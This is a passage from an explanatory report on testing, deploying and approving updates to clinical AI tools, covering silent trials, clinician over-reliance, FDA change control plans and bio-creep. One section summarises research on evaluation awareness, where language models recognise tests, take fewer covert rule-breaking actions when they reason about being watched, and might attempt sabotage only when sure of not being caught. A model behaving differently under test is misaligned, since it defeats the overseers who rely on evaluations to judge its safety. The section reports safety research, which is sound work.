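At 50,000 admissions a year, a 0.12% chance means about 60 admissions would show kinds of failure that never appeared in the test. The estimate is uncertain because it rests on only 12 failures. If five other kinds appeared exactly twice, the standard error would be about √(12 + 2 × 5)/10,000, or 0.047 percentage points. An approximate 95% interval would run from 0.03% to 0.21%, or about 14 to 106 admissions a year.

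The rule does not show how many kinds remain or how serious they are. A total chance of 0.12% could come from 12 kinds that each affect one admission in 10,000, or from 1,200 kinds that each affect one in a million. With more testing, testers would find most of the 12 fairly soon, but they would find only about 60 of the 1,200 even in a year's admissions.

The formula gives an estimate of zero if no kind of failure appears exactly once, but failures may still remain. A failure that affects one admission in 20,000 has a 61% chance of not appearing in 10,000 cases.

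The estimate also depends on how reviewers categorise failures. It rises if they describe each failure in so much detail that it looks unique, and falls to zero if they label them all "missed case". They should therefore agree on the categories before they see the failures. The admissions must also be a random sample of those the alert will be used on, and conditions must stay the same. Stress tests and deliberate searches for failures don't provide a random sample.

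### Models that recognise a test

General-purpose language models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. Ordinary coverage figures do not account for this. If a model recognises every case as a test and behaves more carefully as a result, the tests have not covered its behaviour in use, even if they include every listed condition.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, tested models by giving them opportunities for covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. According to the summary of the evidence in *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), explicit reasoning about being tested can reduce covert actions, and removing that reasoning can increase them. This matters more than models merely recognising a test, because it suggests that a low rate of bad behaviour may partly be an effect of the test.

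Models vary in how well they can recognise tests. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark in which nine leading models had to tell tests from real use in 1,000 transcripts. The best AUC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for tasks in which a model acts through tools. The best model still did worse than a simple human baseline. *EvalDetectBench* measures only the ability to recognise tests. It does not measure the tendency to think about being tested without being asked and to act on the suspicion, because methods for measuring that tendency are still at an early stage.

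The UK AI Security Institute measured whether models could recognise a test when asked and whether they brought up the possibility unprompted. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, placed Anthropic's models and OpenAI's GPT-5 in simulated work at an AI company, with opportunities to sabotage safety research. The table shows how often two of the models said unprompted that they might be in a test.

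| Model | Without written reasoning | With written reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (preview version) | 12.7% | 17.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.5% | 36.3% |

When the researchers asked the models directly, Opus 4.5 was slightly better than Sonnet 4.5 at separating the sabotage scenarios from real use. Its lower figures therefore don't mean that it was worse at recognising tests. A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so counting remarks may miss many cases.

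Souly and colleagues also tried to find out what made the tests recognisable. They recorded how their own staff used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, and recreated the same tasks in their simulator. Even the best model distinguished the recreated tasks from the originals with only 62% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. But the models still rated the sabotage scenarios as more like tests than the real work. The simulated surroundings were therefore fairly realistic, but the unusual tasks still made the scenarios look like tests.

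A test can still be valid if the model suspects it is being tested. Souly and colleagues point out that if the same tasks occur in real use, the model should be just as suspicious there. Suspicion is a greater problem with high-stakes tasks that models seldom receive outside tests. The researchers found no sabotage, but accept that a model might attempt it only when very confident of not being caught.

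*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports eight experiments on 37 openly available models, which suggest that evaluation awareness has several parts. It argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which part they measured. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier could separate test prompts from real-use prompts using the internal activity of each of its six models, with an AUC above 0.7. That doesn't show that the models used this information when choosing an answer. The paper also describes an outside evaluator that declined to judge whether a leading model was misaligned, because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

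This problem affects decision tools built on general-purpose models, such as an assistant that reads a patient's message and recommends how urgently to seek care. Such a model may treat a neatly written case followed by four lettered answers as an exam question. Testing in the product's normal format helps with this too, and developers can check whether the advice changes when the same case looks more like a test.

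This concern doesn't apply to the invented sepsis alert if it is a conventional model trained only on readings from patients' records. Such a model has learned nothing about being tested, and it gives the same output for the same readings whether they come from a test file or a ward. The same is true of the stop-sign detector. Either can do better in testing than in use, but the cause would be a difference in the data or the surrounding system, not the model detecting that it was being tested.

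### What carries over to a new version or setting

Testers measure coverage for one model under assumed conditions. They can reuse the test plan (including the list of conditions, the pairwise tests and the categories of failure) for a later version, but not the results, because the new model may fail a test that the old one passed. According to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, developers can't presume that earlier evidence is still valid after an important change in a system, its tasks or its equipment.

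After retraining, the old neuron-coverage percentage is no longer meaningful, because a neuron in the new network may respond to something quite different. The Good-Turing estimate also has to start again. If the developer updates the invented alert after 5,000 of the 10,000 admissions, the 12 kinds of failure seen once come from two different models, and the 0.12% estimate may not be accurate for either. The old test cases are still useful, especially those close to the point where the old model's decision would change, since Kim and colleagues expect retraining to cause new errors there.

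A change of setting can make the coverage figure misleading even if the model stays the same. Suppose the invented alert has passed tests covering all 1,125 pairs of values, including five possible waits for blood results, all of two hours or less. The hospital then closes its laboratory, as in the earlier example, and results take six hours. The new wait adds 45 pairs, one with each of the five values of the other nine conditions. The old tests still cover 1,125 of 1,170 pairs, or 96%, but every patient whose blood goes to the new laboratory has a combination of values that includes untested pairs.

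Five more tests would bring pairwise coverage back to 100%. The hospital needs to know how many sepsis cases the alert now catches in time, and these tests would provide very little evidence about that.

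## Trying the tool with its users and on live cases before release

Tests on stored records and in simulators examine a tool's output, but they don't show whether that output arrives in time on a working ward or what people do with it. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, cite an alert for sudden kidney injury that performed well on stored data but worsened patients' outcomes in live use.

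Some failures happen before the model produces anything. *STEP* (Campanella, Croken and colleagues, 2026) lists several for software that reads pathology slides: the system may overlook an eligible case, a slide may be unavailable, the computing job may crash, or the result may come too late to use.

Users then have to notice the output and respond sensibly. If the invented sepsis alert only just meets its requirements, it raises 8,000 alerts a year, of which 1,600 are correct. Suppose nurses respond to only 70% of alerts, true or false, because they also have to attend to monitors, pumps and telephones. Only 1,120 of the 2,000 sepsis patients (56%) then benefit from a response. Ignoring alerts can be reasonable when almost all of them are false, as they were in the hourly count of Epic's sepsis model by Tuttle and colleagues. Relying on the alert too much is also dangerous, because nurses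 may stop looking for sepsis in the 400 patients it misses.

### Four steps towards release

In a simulation, staff work with the tool on invented patients. In a silent trial, also called shadow mode, the tool runs on live cases but the people making decisions can't see its output. A limited release gives the tool to a few users under close supervision. In a randomised comparison, researchers choose at random which patients or wards get the tool.

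| Step | Question it can answer | Reason to keep it | Reason to skip it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulation with users | Do people notice bad advice? | Bad advice can't harm a patient | People may behave differently at work |
| Silent trial | Do the inputs arrive, and are the predictions right on current cases? | It finds faults before anyone relies on the tool | It delays a tool that may help |
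| Limited release | Do people use the output as intended? | A fault affects few people | It is too small to reveal rare harms |
| Randomised comparison | Are people better off with the tool? | It separates the tool's effect from other changes | It is slow and expensive |

Ordinary software companies follow a similar order. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) describes shadow deployments, then canary releases, which send a small share of traffic to the new version, and A/B tests, which compare versions by their effect on the business. A company that can reverse a bad release in minutes might reasonably skip the earlier steps. A hospital can switch off an alert just as quickly, but that doesn't undo the harm to a patient whose sepsis the staff have already missed.

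The first two steps can be done in either order, or at the same time, because neither depends on the other's results. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* puts the silent trial before studies of how clinicians react, but starting with simulation can expose a confusing screen before anyone pays to connect the tool to a hospital's records.

### A simulated intensive care unit

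Festor and colleagues asked 38 intensive-care doctors to treat patients with sepsis in a simulated ward, with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. The doctors chose doses of fluid and vasopressor for the next hour, saw advice on a screen, and chose again. They then said whether they would stop a machine that was about to carry out the advice.

The researchers wrote the advice themselves. Unsafe advice meant an extreme dose, much as in the hazard scenarios for the AI Clinician. Each doctor saw six patients, four with safe advice and two with unsafe advice, for a total of 228 trials. The first patient's advice was always safe, to establish some trust.

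The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe advice and 29% of the safe advice. The study's abstract gives a rejection rate of 92% for unsafe advice, but this includes cases in which a doctor asked for a senior opinion instead of stopping the advice. The 29% counts only outright stops, so comparing it with the 92% makes the doctors look better at telling safe advice from unsafe than they were. Doctors wanted a senior opinion in 40% of trials before they had seen any advice and in 57% after they had seen unsafe advice, so many of these requests weren't a reaction to a dangerous dose.

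The screen also showed four kinds of explanation, such as the five readings that had most influenced the advice. The 19 doctors with usable data from eye-tracking glasses looked at the advice screen 37% more when the advice was unsafe, but they didn't look more at the explanations, or go back to the chart and monitor to check. This is evidence against relying on explanations to catch bad advice, but it doesn't show that the explanations were useless, because no doctor worked without them. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations can occasionally increase trust in incorrect advice.

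In one unsafe case per doctor, the nurse followed a script and tried three times to change the doctor's mind. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, switched from stopping the unsafe advice to accepting it. With so few doctors, the true share of doctors who would switch could be from about 1% to 18%.

Several features of the simulation probably made unsafe advice easier to catch than it would be in practice. The doctors had no time pressure, they knew nobody had tested the system on live patients, and the unsafe doses were extreme. A third of the advice was unsafe. A tool close to release should make far fewer mistakes, and people tend to check less carefully when mistakes are rare. But a real unit has pharmacists, other doctors and later readings that could reveal an error.

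### Whether a human check makes a tool safe

The simulation supports the claim that doctors catch most extreme errors when they are looking for them. This is weaker than the argument developers often make, that a tool is safe because a person makes the final decision. If a dosing tool made 10,000 recommendations and 1% were unsafe, doctors who behaved as they did in the simulation would stop 83 of the 100 unsafe ones and let 17 through. They would also stop about 2,870 safe ones, so fewer than 3% of those they stopped would be unsafe. After months of this, they might well check less carefully.

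People can do much worse when the error is less obvious. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones, so expertise isn't enough protection. The figures don't predict the error rate in a clinic, because the researchers built up trust with ten correct suggestions and then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. The intensive-care doctors may have done better partly because they had to commit to a dose before seeing the advice.

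To measure over-reliance, researchers also need to know how often people would have made the same mistake without the tool. To find this out, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, ran the tool in every consultation but showed its suggestions in only some. Thirteen family doctors held 260 consultations with a simulated patient. The correct diagnosis was among their top three 74.6% of the time when they could see the tool's suggestions and 62.3% when they couldn't. When the tool was wrong, their first diagnosis matched its error 55.8% of the time if they could see its suggestions and 38.8% if they couldn't. Most of the agreement with wrong advice would therefore probably have happened anyway. The difference of 17 percentage points wasn't statistically significant, but the study was too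 small to rule out a serious effect. One author works for the company that makes the tool.

Agreement between users can also be misleading. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, tested a tool that finds side effects of cancer immunotherapy in doctors' notes. In a randomised study with 17 research staff, the tool cut the median time per note from 428 to 242 seconds. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the staff's agreement about the severity of current side effects rose from 0.22 to 0.85 on one set of notes and from 0.51 to 0.82 on another. But the share of correct severity labels rose only from 80% to 84%, which wasn't a significant change. The staff may have agreed more because they all followed the tool, even when it was wrong. Gallifant and colleagues acknowledge this risk and say their study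 couldn't distinguish consistency from complacency.

Some evidence from live care is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a 2026 randomised trial, looked for signs that specialists were copying a chatbot's assessments. A program used to identify which doctors' notes came from consultations with the chatbot did little better than chance. This is good evidence against wholesale copying but weaker evidence against over-reliance, which matters most in the few cases where the chatbot is wrong. A comparison of all the notes could easily miss those cases.

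A safety case should include a claim about the share of the tool's errors that users catch, rather than assume that the human check works. The evidence should come from tests containing errors as subtle and almost as rare as the tool's own.

### What silent trials have found

A silent trial runs the frozen tool on live data. Besides accuracy, testers record how many eligible cases the system found, how many runs failed and how long each result took. For the invented sepsis alert, they would also compare the time of each hidden alert with the time treatment began.

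According to *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare*, the length of a silent trial depends on how common the outcome is and how far ahead the model predicts. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports a six-month trial at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, in which a model predicted how long 1,052 children would stay. Every child's actual stay could be compared with the prediction. The same number of admissions to the invented hospital would include only about 42 sepsis cases, and collecting the 470 or so that the developer needs would take about three months.

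Gallifant and colleagues ran their side-effect tool silently from May to July 2025, on 884 notes. They measured it with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if the tool finds most real events and most of the events it reports are real. The tool's F1 for detecting current side effects had been 0.92 on stored notes. In the silent trial, it was 0.72 for current events and 0.79 for past ones. The later scores also cover two other kinds of label, but the tool had scored at least 0.92 on each of those too, so the change of measure probably doesn't explain the fall. The researchers attribute it to newer note templates, different ways of writing and a wider range of patients.

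Other results vary. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reviews 18 studies of clinical AI after development. In one, published in 2022, a model for predicting kidney obstruction in children performed markedly worse in its first silent trial. In another, a model remained stable although clinical conditions were changing. Silent trials are becoming more common, and Campanella and colleagues cite a review that found 75 of them in 16 countries. But El Arab and colleagues note that there is still no formal guidance on how to run one.

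Nobody seems to have counted how often a silent trial changes the decision to release a tool. The results of one British trial of software that reads chest X-rays helped to set the software's configuration and prepare its safety case, according to *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*. Gallifant and colleagues call for tests at other institutions and trials of patients' outcomes, but don't report a decision on release. Counting published trials might not give a reliable answer, because a hospital that drops a poor tool has little reason to publish the results. A hospital should decide before its trial which results would prevent release.

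### A silent trial outside medicine

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a model for deciding who should receive rental assistance before they become homeless. In September 2022, the researchers used it to list the 100 people most at risk, while officials continued to allocate assistance in the usual way. Over the next year, 22 of the 100 used homelessness services, about the share that earlier tests had suggested. Only 12 of the 100 received rental assistance, so the existing process mostly overlooked the people the model identified.

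This result supports a claim about prediction, but it doesn't show that paying these people's rent would have kept them housed. Some may have lost their homes after a family breakdown or an illness. The researchers therefore planned a randomised trial of the assistance.

The example also shows the ethical problem with running a tool silently, since for a year the researchers had a list of people in danger and nobody acted on it. *Transforming sepsis management* raises the same objection to withholding sepsis predictions, especially when patients haven't consented. Suppose staff at the invented hospital overlook 300 sepsis cases a year and the alert would catch 80% of them. A three-month silent trial would then withhold a useful warning about 60 patients. This is a strong reason to end the trial as soon as it has enough cases, but a weaker reason to skip it, because until then nobody knows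 whether the alert works on live data.

### When people start to act on the output

Even a long silent trial can't show what happens once people respond to the tool. *High Time for Pathology AI* points out that such a trial can't directly establish whether a tool reduces pathologists' workload or reporting time. The sepsis alert could get identical results in silent trials at two hospitals, then save lives at one and waste time at the other because only the first has a doctor free to respond at night. A silent trial also can't show whether the alert distracts staff, because they don't see it. The problem is worse for a chatbot, because the patient's next message depends on the chatbot's last answer, so testers can't observe a whole conversation silently.

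A limited release begins to fill this gap. Suppose the hospital turns on the invented alert in 4 of its 20 wards for three months. If the wards are alike, those four will have about 100 sepsis cases and 400 alerts. If nurses respond to 90% of alerts within 30 minutes, 400 alerts are enough to estimate that share to within about three percentage points, but 100 cases are far too few to detect a change in deaths. Supervisors should also ask nurses why they dismissed alerts. Nurses may respond faster while supervisors are watching, so the hospital should measure response times again after the supervisors leave. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories* recommends suspending a tool when required inputs are missing or its performance falls outside limits set in advance.

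Live use alone can't show that the tool caused an improvement. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* discusses a study of TREWS, a sepsis alert, in 6,877 patients at five hospitals. After adjustment for differences between patients, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. But quick confirmation wasn't randomly assigned. Clinicians may have confirmed alerts sooner for patients whose sepsis was easier to recognise and treat, or on wards with more staff.

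Randomisation deals with this problem, but it can take years. Suppose 20% of sepsis patients die without the hypothetical alert and 17% die with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, the hospital would need about 2,600 sepsis patients in each group, which would take more than two and a half years of admissions. If it randomised individual patients, nurses might start watching more closely for sepsis in everyone, which would hide part of the benefit. Randomising whole wards reduces this problem but requires even more patients, because those on the same ward resemble each other. The hospital could get an answer sooner by measuring the time to antibiotics, but faster treatment is only a proxy for survival.

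*Transforming sepsis management* reports that prospective trials support fewer than 10% of the AI-enabled devices approved by the FDA. Skipping a randomised trial is hardest to defend when a tool changes treatment, because even a plausible alert can do harm, as the kidney-injury case showed. The strongest case for skipping one is a tool that saves clerical work and produces output users can quickly check against the original text.

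A long trial also relies on the tool staying the same. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) cites an argument by Rosenthal and colleagues that this is increasingly unrealistic and that trials should allow updates under agreed rules. Such a trial would evaluate the tool together with its update process, so it would provide less evidence about any single version.

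## Approving updates after release

Developers usually update a tool after release, as they collect more patient records and better training methods appear. But the evidence in the safety case came from the old model.

A regulator can approve each significant change separately, approve a procedure for making changes, or let the model keep learning in use without approving the changes.

Separate approval of each update lets an outsider examine every version, but patients have to wait for improvements. Almarie and colleagues found that the FDA took a median of 162 days to review the machine-learning devices it authorised in 2024. If an update raised the invented sepsis alert's sensitivity from 80% to 84%, a wait of 162 days would mean about 36 more missed cases. But if the developer has overestimated the update, the wait protects patients from it.

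Approving each update separately also takes up a lot of regulators' time. *Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Carvalho, Mascarenhas and colleagues, 2025) reports that by the end of 2024 the FDA had approved 1,678 devices through its strictest route and received 53,315 applications to change them, about 32 per device. (The paper prints the average as 3,177, apparently missing a decimal point.) These figures cover all kinds of medical device. A developer who retrains a model every month could apply far more often.

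If the regulator approves a procedure instead, it examines the planned changes and their tests once, before release. This suits changes that the developer can foresee. It also makes the quality of the tests more important, because outsiders might not see the results before the new version is used on patients. A model that keeps learning in use could adapt fastest to a new virus or a new laboratory, but nobody would have tested the version used on today's patients.

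### The three parts of a change control plan

The US version of an approved procedure is the predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which the FDA authorises together with the device. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, a manufacturer needs no further approval for a change that follows the plan, provided the device remains safe and effective. The FDA's current, non-binding recommendations are in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), which replaced a version from December 2024. The table shows the three parts of a plan, with a short invented example for the sepsis alert.

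| Part | What it should contain | Invented plan for the sepsis alert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Description of modifications | Each planned change and the reason for it | Once a year, retrain the model on recent records, using the same inputs |
| Modification protocol | How the developer will collect data, retrain, test and release, with pass marks set in advance | On new cases, the new version must catch at least 80% of sepsis cases, and at least 20% of its alerts must be right; otherwise the old version stays |
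| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together | Retraining may make the alert worse for patients on steroids, so test them separately |

According to Carvalho and colleagues, the description should be specific enough for someone to test each change. It should also cover whether the change happens automatically or a person makes it, and whether every site receives the same version. Suitable changes include retraining on new data, accepting a new kind of input and working with new equipment. The protocol also covers how the developer will tell users about an update.

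The impact assessment must consider combined effects because two changes that do little harm separately can do more together. Suppose one update to the invented alert raises its threshold slightly to reduce false alarms, and another lets it accept results from a new lactate analyser that reads slightly low. Each update alone might cause the alert to miss only a few cases. Together, the higher threshold and lower readings could cause it to miss a patient whose score was just above the old threshold.

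The plan doesn't cover every change a manufacturer might want to make. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the guidance also explains when a change still requires a new submission. For example, using the hypothetical alert on children's wards would be outside the plan above, and the developer would probably need a new approval.

Few manufacturers have a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), although the published counts differ. Almarie and colleagues found one in the public summaries of 28 of the 168 machine-learning devices authorised in 2024 (17%). *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Dabek and colleagues found 43 plans among 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%). Carvalho and colleagues count only 15 AI devices with a plan up to the end of 2024, which is consistent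 with 28 in 2024 alone only if the researchers defined a plan or an AI device differently. On any of these counts, most manufacturers still rely on the ordinary rules for changes.

Dabek and colleagues also found an impact assessment in 72% of the plans and a scheme for notifying users in 74%. Among the plans with such a scheme, 70% used changes to the label or the instructions, and only 33% used a notice in the software. A nurse who works with an alert every day may never reread its instructions, so the hospital would have to tell the nurse about the update.

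The August 2025 guidance still seems to be the latest for AI-enabled devices. Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* reports that the FDA's priorities for 2026 include finishing separate guidance on change control plans for medical devices in general.

### Fibresolve version 2

In July 2026 the manufacturer of Fibresolve published an unusually detailed account of an update made under a plan. The software analyses chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. The FDA authorised version 1 in 2024. Version 2 adds a second neural network that also takes the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath). If any of these is missing, the software uses version 1.

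Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for the manufacturer, IMVARIA, compared the two versions in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*. They ran version 2 on the same 300 patients used to validate version 1, 83 of whom had the disease.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Change (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
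| Specificity | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

The plan required version 2 to be non-inferior to version 1, which meant that any loss of performance had to be smaller than a set margin, here 10 percentage points. A new version passes if the whole interval estimated for the change in performance lies above −10 points. Version 2 passed easily, as the lower end of the interval for sensitivity was −1.2 points.

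Testing both versions on the same patients makes the comparison more precise, because differences between patient groups can't affect it. The two versions disagreed on only 10 of the 300 patients. The reported scores imply that version 2 was right on eight of them and version 1 on two. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 11% of the time. So the study is good evidence that version 2 isn't much worse on these patients, but weak evidence that it is better.

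The test on the 300 cases can't show how well either version works on patients today, because the cases came from registries and trials that collected their patients between 2005 and 2018. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues also accept that their study isn't an independent external validation. None of the 300 patients was in the training data, but the company already knew how version 1 had performed on them. Each further version tested on the same group will make the results less trustworthy, as with any reused test set.

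The margin is a bigger concern for future updates than for this one, since version 2 would have passed with a margin of 2 points. A loss of 10 points from a sensitivity of 41% would mean missing about a quarter of the patients version 1 detects. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues say they based the margin on the lower end of the interval for version 1's performance, which was 31.0% for sensitivity. That is a poor basis, because a smaller original study would have produced a wider interval and therefore a more lenient margin. The margin should depend on how many missed diagnoses doctors and patients would accept in return for the benefits of an update.

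The plan also requires each version to show a sensitivity above 30% and a specificity above 80%. These fixed thresholds will matter more with version 3, because the previous version will no longer be the original model. A comparison with version 2 could allow a second loss of performance on top of the first.

### How acceptable updates add up to a worse tool

Statisticians who study drug trials warn of bio-creep. One company shows that drug B is not much worse than drug A, then another shows that drug C is not much worse than drug B. After several rounds, the newest drug may be much worse than the first, even though every trial met its own standard.

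The invented sepsis alert shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose its true sensitivity starts at 86%. An update is approved if it loses no more than 5 percentage points compared with the current version, and each update actually loses 2. The tests are large enough to measure the loss accurately, so every update passes.

| Version | True sensitivity | Loss against the current version | Loss against the original |
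| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 86% | – | – |
| Update 1 | 84% | 2 points | 2 points |
| Update 2 | 82% | 2 points | 4 points |
| Update 3 | 80% | 2 points | 6 points |
| Update 4 | 78% | 2 points | 8 points |

After four updates, the alert is below its minimum of 80% and misses 440 sepsis cases a year, up from 280 originally. If the developer had compared every update with the original version, no version below 81% could have passed. The third update would have failed, and the alert would have stayed at 82%.

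Comparing each update with the original can allow a large drop from one version to the next. If the first few updates raise the sensitivity to 92%, a later version that catches only 81% of cases would still be within 5 points of the original, so the hospital could lose 11 points in one update. The comparison also depends on the original's sensitivity. If the original had caught 83% of cases, the rule would have accepted 78%. The developer should therefore keep the absolute requirement of 80% as well.

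A smaller margin slows bio-creep, but it requires many more cases. If the old and new versions are equally sensitive and disagree on a share q of sepsis cases, then to have an 80% chance of passing with a margin of d, at the usual 5% significance level, the developer needs about

n = 6.2 × q/d².

The table assumes that the versions disagree on 10% of cases, and compares the invented hospital with another one a tenth of its size.

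| Margin | Sepsis cases needed | Invented hospital (2,000 cases a year) | Small hospital (200 cases a year) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 points | 250 | 6–7 weeks | 15 months |
| 2 points | 1,550 | 9 months | Almost 8 years |
| 1 point | 6,200 | 3 years | 31 years |

A developer who wants frequent updates has a strong reason to ask for a wide margin, and the regulator should expect this when it reviews the plan.

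### Policies for a sequence of updates

*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) uses simulations to test rules for approving updates. It defines an update as acceptable if neither sensitivity nor specificity falls by more than 5 points and at least one of them improves.

Even requiring each update to improve at least one measure doesn't prevent bio-creep. In one simulation, the developer proposes a model that is 2.5 points worse in sensitivity and 1.25 points better in specificity. The next is 2.5 points worse in specificity and 1.25 points better in sensitivity. Each is acceptable compared with the model before it, but together the two updates leave the model 1.25 points worse on both measures. A well-meaning developer could produce such a series by making the model simpler or cheaper each time.

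Repeated testing can also let a bad model through by chance. A test at the 5% significance level has about a 1 in 20 chance of approving a model that is just bad enough that it should be rejected. If a developer proposes 20 such models and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one is approved is 64%.

Feng and colleagues designed a policy that addresses both problems. A new model is compared with every version approved so far, starting with the oldest, and is rejected as soon as one comparison fails to show that it is acceptable. The policy also has an error budget, which in the simulations limited the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 over any 15 rounds. Each test used part of the budget, and that part became available again once the test was more than 15 rounds old. A variant gives the developer extra budget whenever a version proves better than the last version that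 earned extra budget. Versions that are only acceptable don't earn any, because a developer could otherwise keep collecting it by alternating between two acceptable models.

The table gives average sensitivity. In the first simulation, the proposed models gradually get worse. In the second, they improve for 15 rounds and then alternate between getting worse and getting better. In the third, they improve as training data accumulate.

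| Policy | Final sensitivity, models getting worse | Final sensitivity, models rising and falling | Average sensitivity over time, models improving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |
| Approve everything | No useful predictions | 71.1% | 92.2% |
| Compare with the current version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% |
| Compare with the original | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% |
| Compare with all approved versions, with an error budget | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% |

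Comparing updates with the current version failed badly when the models were getting worse, and comparing them with the original lost much of the earlier improvement in the second simulation. The policy with an error budget avoided both failures. In the third simulation it was slower to approve good models, so patients had a less sensitive model on average, although almost all the policies that allowed updates ended at about 95% sensitivity. A regulator who trusts the developer might reasonably prefer a faster policy, but has to choose before knowing which kind of models the developer will propose.

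These results come from 50 runs of each simulation, with a patient population that did not change over time. Feng and colleagues also ran a simulation in which the population changed, so the better of two models one month could be the worse one later. In that simulation, the policy with an error budget had an average sensitivity of 68.7%, compared with 71.2% for never updating. It approved models because they had recently done well, just before they began to do badly.

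The policy can't run indefinitely either. If the window never closes, the budget eventually runs out and no more updates can pass, while a shorter window allows errors to accumulate over the years. Feng and colleagues suggest a full expert review every couple of years, with an automatic policy handling the updates in between. This seems sensible for the sepsis alert, because the experts could also check whether the original requirements still fit the hospital.

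### Whether the model or the patients changed

All these comparisons require both versions to face the same patients. If a developer instead tests each version on the newest patients and compares the scores, a harder group can hide an improvement and an easier group can hide a decline. Burgon and colleagues propose three measures to separate these effects. Let S be any performance score. Then

learning = S(new model on new data) − S(old model on new data)

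potential = S(old model on old data) − S(old model on new data).

Learning is the improvement due to the update. Potential is how much the old model's score falls because the data changed, so it shows how much performance there is to recover.

Suppose the old version of the invented alert had an AUC of 0.82 on last year's patients. On this year's patients, the old version scores 0.76 and the new one 0.81. The patients became harder to classify, and the update recovered most of the loss. Learning is the new version's gain over the old one on this year's patients, 0.81 − 0.76 = 0.05. Potential is the old version's drop from last year's patients to this year's, 0.82 − 0.76 = 0.06. The change in the published score is always learning minus potential, here 0.05 − 0.06 = −0.01, so the published score falls from 0.82 to 0.81 even though the new version does better than the old one on this year's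 patients.

The third measure, retention, shows how well the new model performs on the data sets used to evaluate earlier versions:

retention = w₁ × S(new model on data set 1) + w₂ × S(new model on data set 2) + …

The weights add up to 1. Burgon and colleagues make each weight about 39% smaller than that of the next newer data set, because old data gradually becomes less relevant. With three earlier data sets, the weights are 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19, from newest to oldest. If the new model scores 0.80, 0.78 and 0.60 on them, retention is about 0.76. That looks respectable, even though the model does poorly on the oldest data set. If the hospital still treats patients like those in the oldest set, the developer should report the three scores separately.

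Burgon and colleagues tried the measures on a model that classifies chest X-rays, changing the mix of patients with each update. When they kept most of the network fixed, its score fell steadily. Learning stayed below potential at every update while retention was stable, so the model had failed to adapt rather than forgotten what it had learned. In a simulation with faster changes, the highest score came when potential was lowest, so the patients in that test were probably just easier to classify.

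Burgon and colleagues set no pass marks for these measures, so the measures alone can't determine whether an update should be approved. They could still reveal bio-creep. In the example of the alert that loses 2 points with each update, the learning measure would be −2 points every time, and the running total would be −8 after the fourth update. To calculate these measures, the developer has to keep the old models and test sets usable.

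### Changes determined in advance under EU law

Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act takes a similar approach. Developers of high-risk systems, which include AI-enabled medical devices, must have them assessed against the Act's requirements before release, and again after a "substantial modification". For a system that continues to learn after release, a change doesn't count as substantial if the developer specified it at the time of the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation.

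Like a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act lets a developer obtain agreement to a change before making it. The FDA recommends a separate plan with a protocol and acceptance criteria, whereas Article 43(4) sets out no such structure. Carvalho and colleagues complain that the Act leaves unclear which changes are substantial and gives no detailed method for controlling them. Article 96 requires the European Commission to develop guidelines on substantial modification.

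A manufacturer selling the invented alert in both markets could reasonably write one plan to the American standard and include it in its European documentation. This wouldn't guarantee European acceptance, because medical devices must also comply with the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which may require a new assessment of an update even if the AI Act does not.

### Models that keep learning

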